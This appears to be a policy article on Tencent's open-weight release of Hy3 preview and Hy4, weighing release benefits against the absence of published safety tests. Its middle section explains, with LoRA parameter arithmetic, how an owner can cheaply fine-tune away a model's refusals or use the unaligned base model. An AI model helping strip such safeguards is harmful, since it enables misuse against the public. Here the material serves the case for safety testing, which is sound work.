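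There are many such copies of Hy3 preview. Hugging Face showed 60,712 downloads over one month and 84,475 over another, although these counts include repeat and automated downloads. Some users also publish their own versions. 0xSero's *Hy3-299B-FP8* is a compressed version that takes up 300 gigabytes, about half the original size, and it would still be available if Tencent deleted its own files. The 2025 licence requires users to delete the model if Tencent terminates their rights, but Tencent has no practical way to check that they have.

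Filters and account bans belong to the hosted service and don't come with the download. The model's trained tendency to refuse does, but the owner of a copy can train it away. Tencent's own tools support LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the matrices. For a matrix with a rows and b columns, a correction of rank r has

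r × (a + b)

parameters. At a rank of 16, a common choice, correcting all the attention matrices in Hy3 preview's 80 layers takes about 45 million parameters, or 0.015% of the model. That fits in a file of about 90 megabytes, which one person can make and thousands can download. Researchers have shown with other open models that a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to remove most refusals.

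An attacker might not need to remove the model's refusals, because Tencent also published the base model, which hasn't been through the post-training that normally teaches a model to refuse. The base model is harder to use, but anyone with examples of the behaviour they want can fine-tune it. The most informative test of an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities is therefore one run with the refusals removed.

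The model needs a server with eight large GPUs, which offers some protection. Most people can't run it on their home computers, but they could rent a server for a few hours.

### The case for releasing the weights

The best argument for releasing Hy3 preview is that the release probably added little risk. GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, which had slightly higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, were already available, and DeepSeek released its V4 previews a day later. Someone looking for a downloadable model to write attack code had other options of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.6 was stronger, but it is a poor comparison because Anthropic can monitor its users, while Tencent has no way to monitor people running their own copies of Hy3 preview.

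One weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it by pointing to other developers' models, so a series of releases can raise the risk substantially even if each adds very little. The argument also holds only if models with similar coding scores have similar dangerous abilities. A model with unusually good knowledge of virology could be an exception, and only testing would reveal that.

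The benefits of releasing the weights are easier to see. SiliconFlow could undercut Tencent's price only because it had them. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own servers without sending confidential documents to another company, although the 2025 licence would prohibit the hospital from using it for automated medical decisions. Researchers can study the network's internal workings, repeat a test years later on the same model, and try attacks that a hosted service would block. Access makes this scrutiny possible, but someone still has to do the work and publish the results.

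On balance, the case for releasing the weights of a model of this ability in April 2026 looks fairly strong, but it does not justify leaving out the safety results. Running a set of standard tests costs very little compared with training a 295-billion-parameter model, and Tencent could have published the results without losing any of the benefits of release.

Users who run the model themselves would also benefit from those results. Running it on their own servers can keep their data private, but doesn't show whether the model writes subtly insecure code in some situations.

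### The promise for Hy4

When Tencent launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it promised to publish a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model's abilities and risks. DoNews reports that the company also promised to work towards more responsible open-sourcing, with particular attention to cyber and biological risks.

Tencent released the weights on 20 November. Neither the launch announcement alone nor a general statement of good intentions would be enough to show whether it has kept these two promises. A useful card would describe the cyber and biological tests, give the results with and without refusals, and explain what result would have led Tencent to withhold the weights.

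Even a very good card would have come late for Hy4 preview, whose weights Willison found on Hugging Face on 29 August, more than two months before the promise. The finished model had more training and new abilities, so testing it before release was still worthwhile. But if those tests had found a serious biological risk that the preview shared, Tencent could not have withdrawn the preview from people who had already downloaded it.
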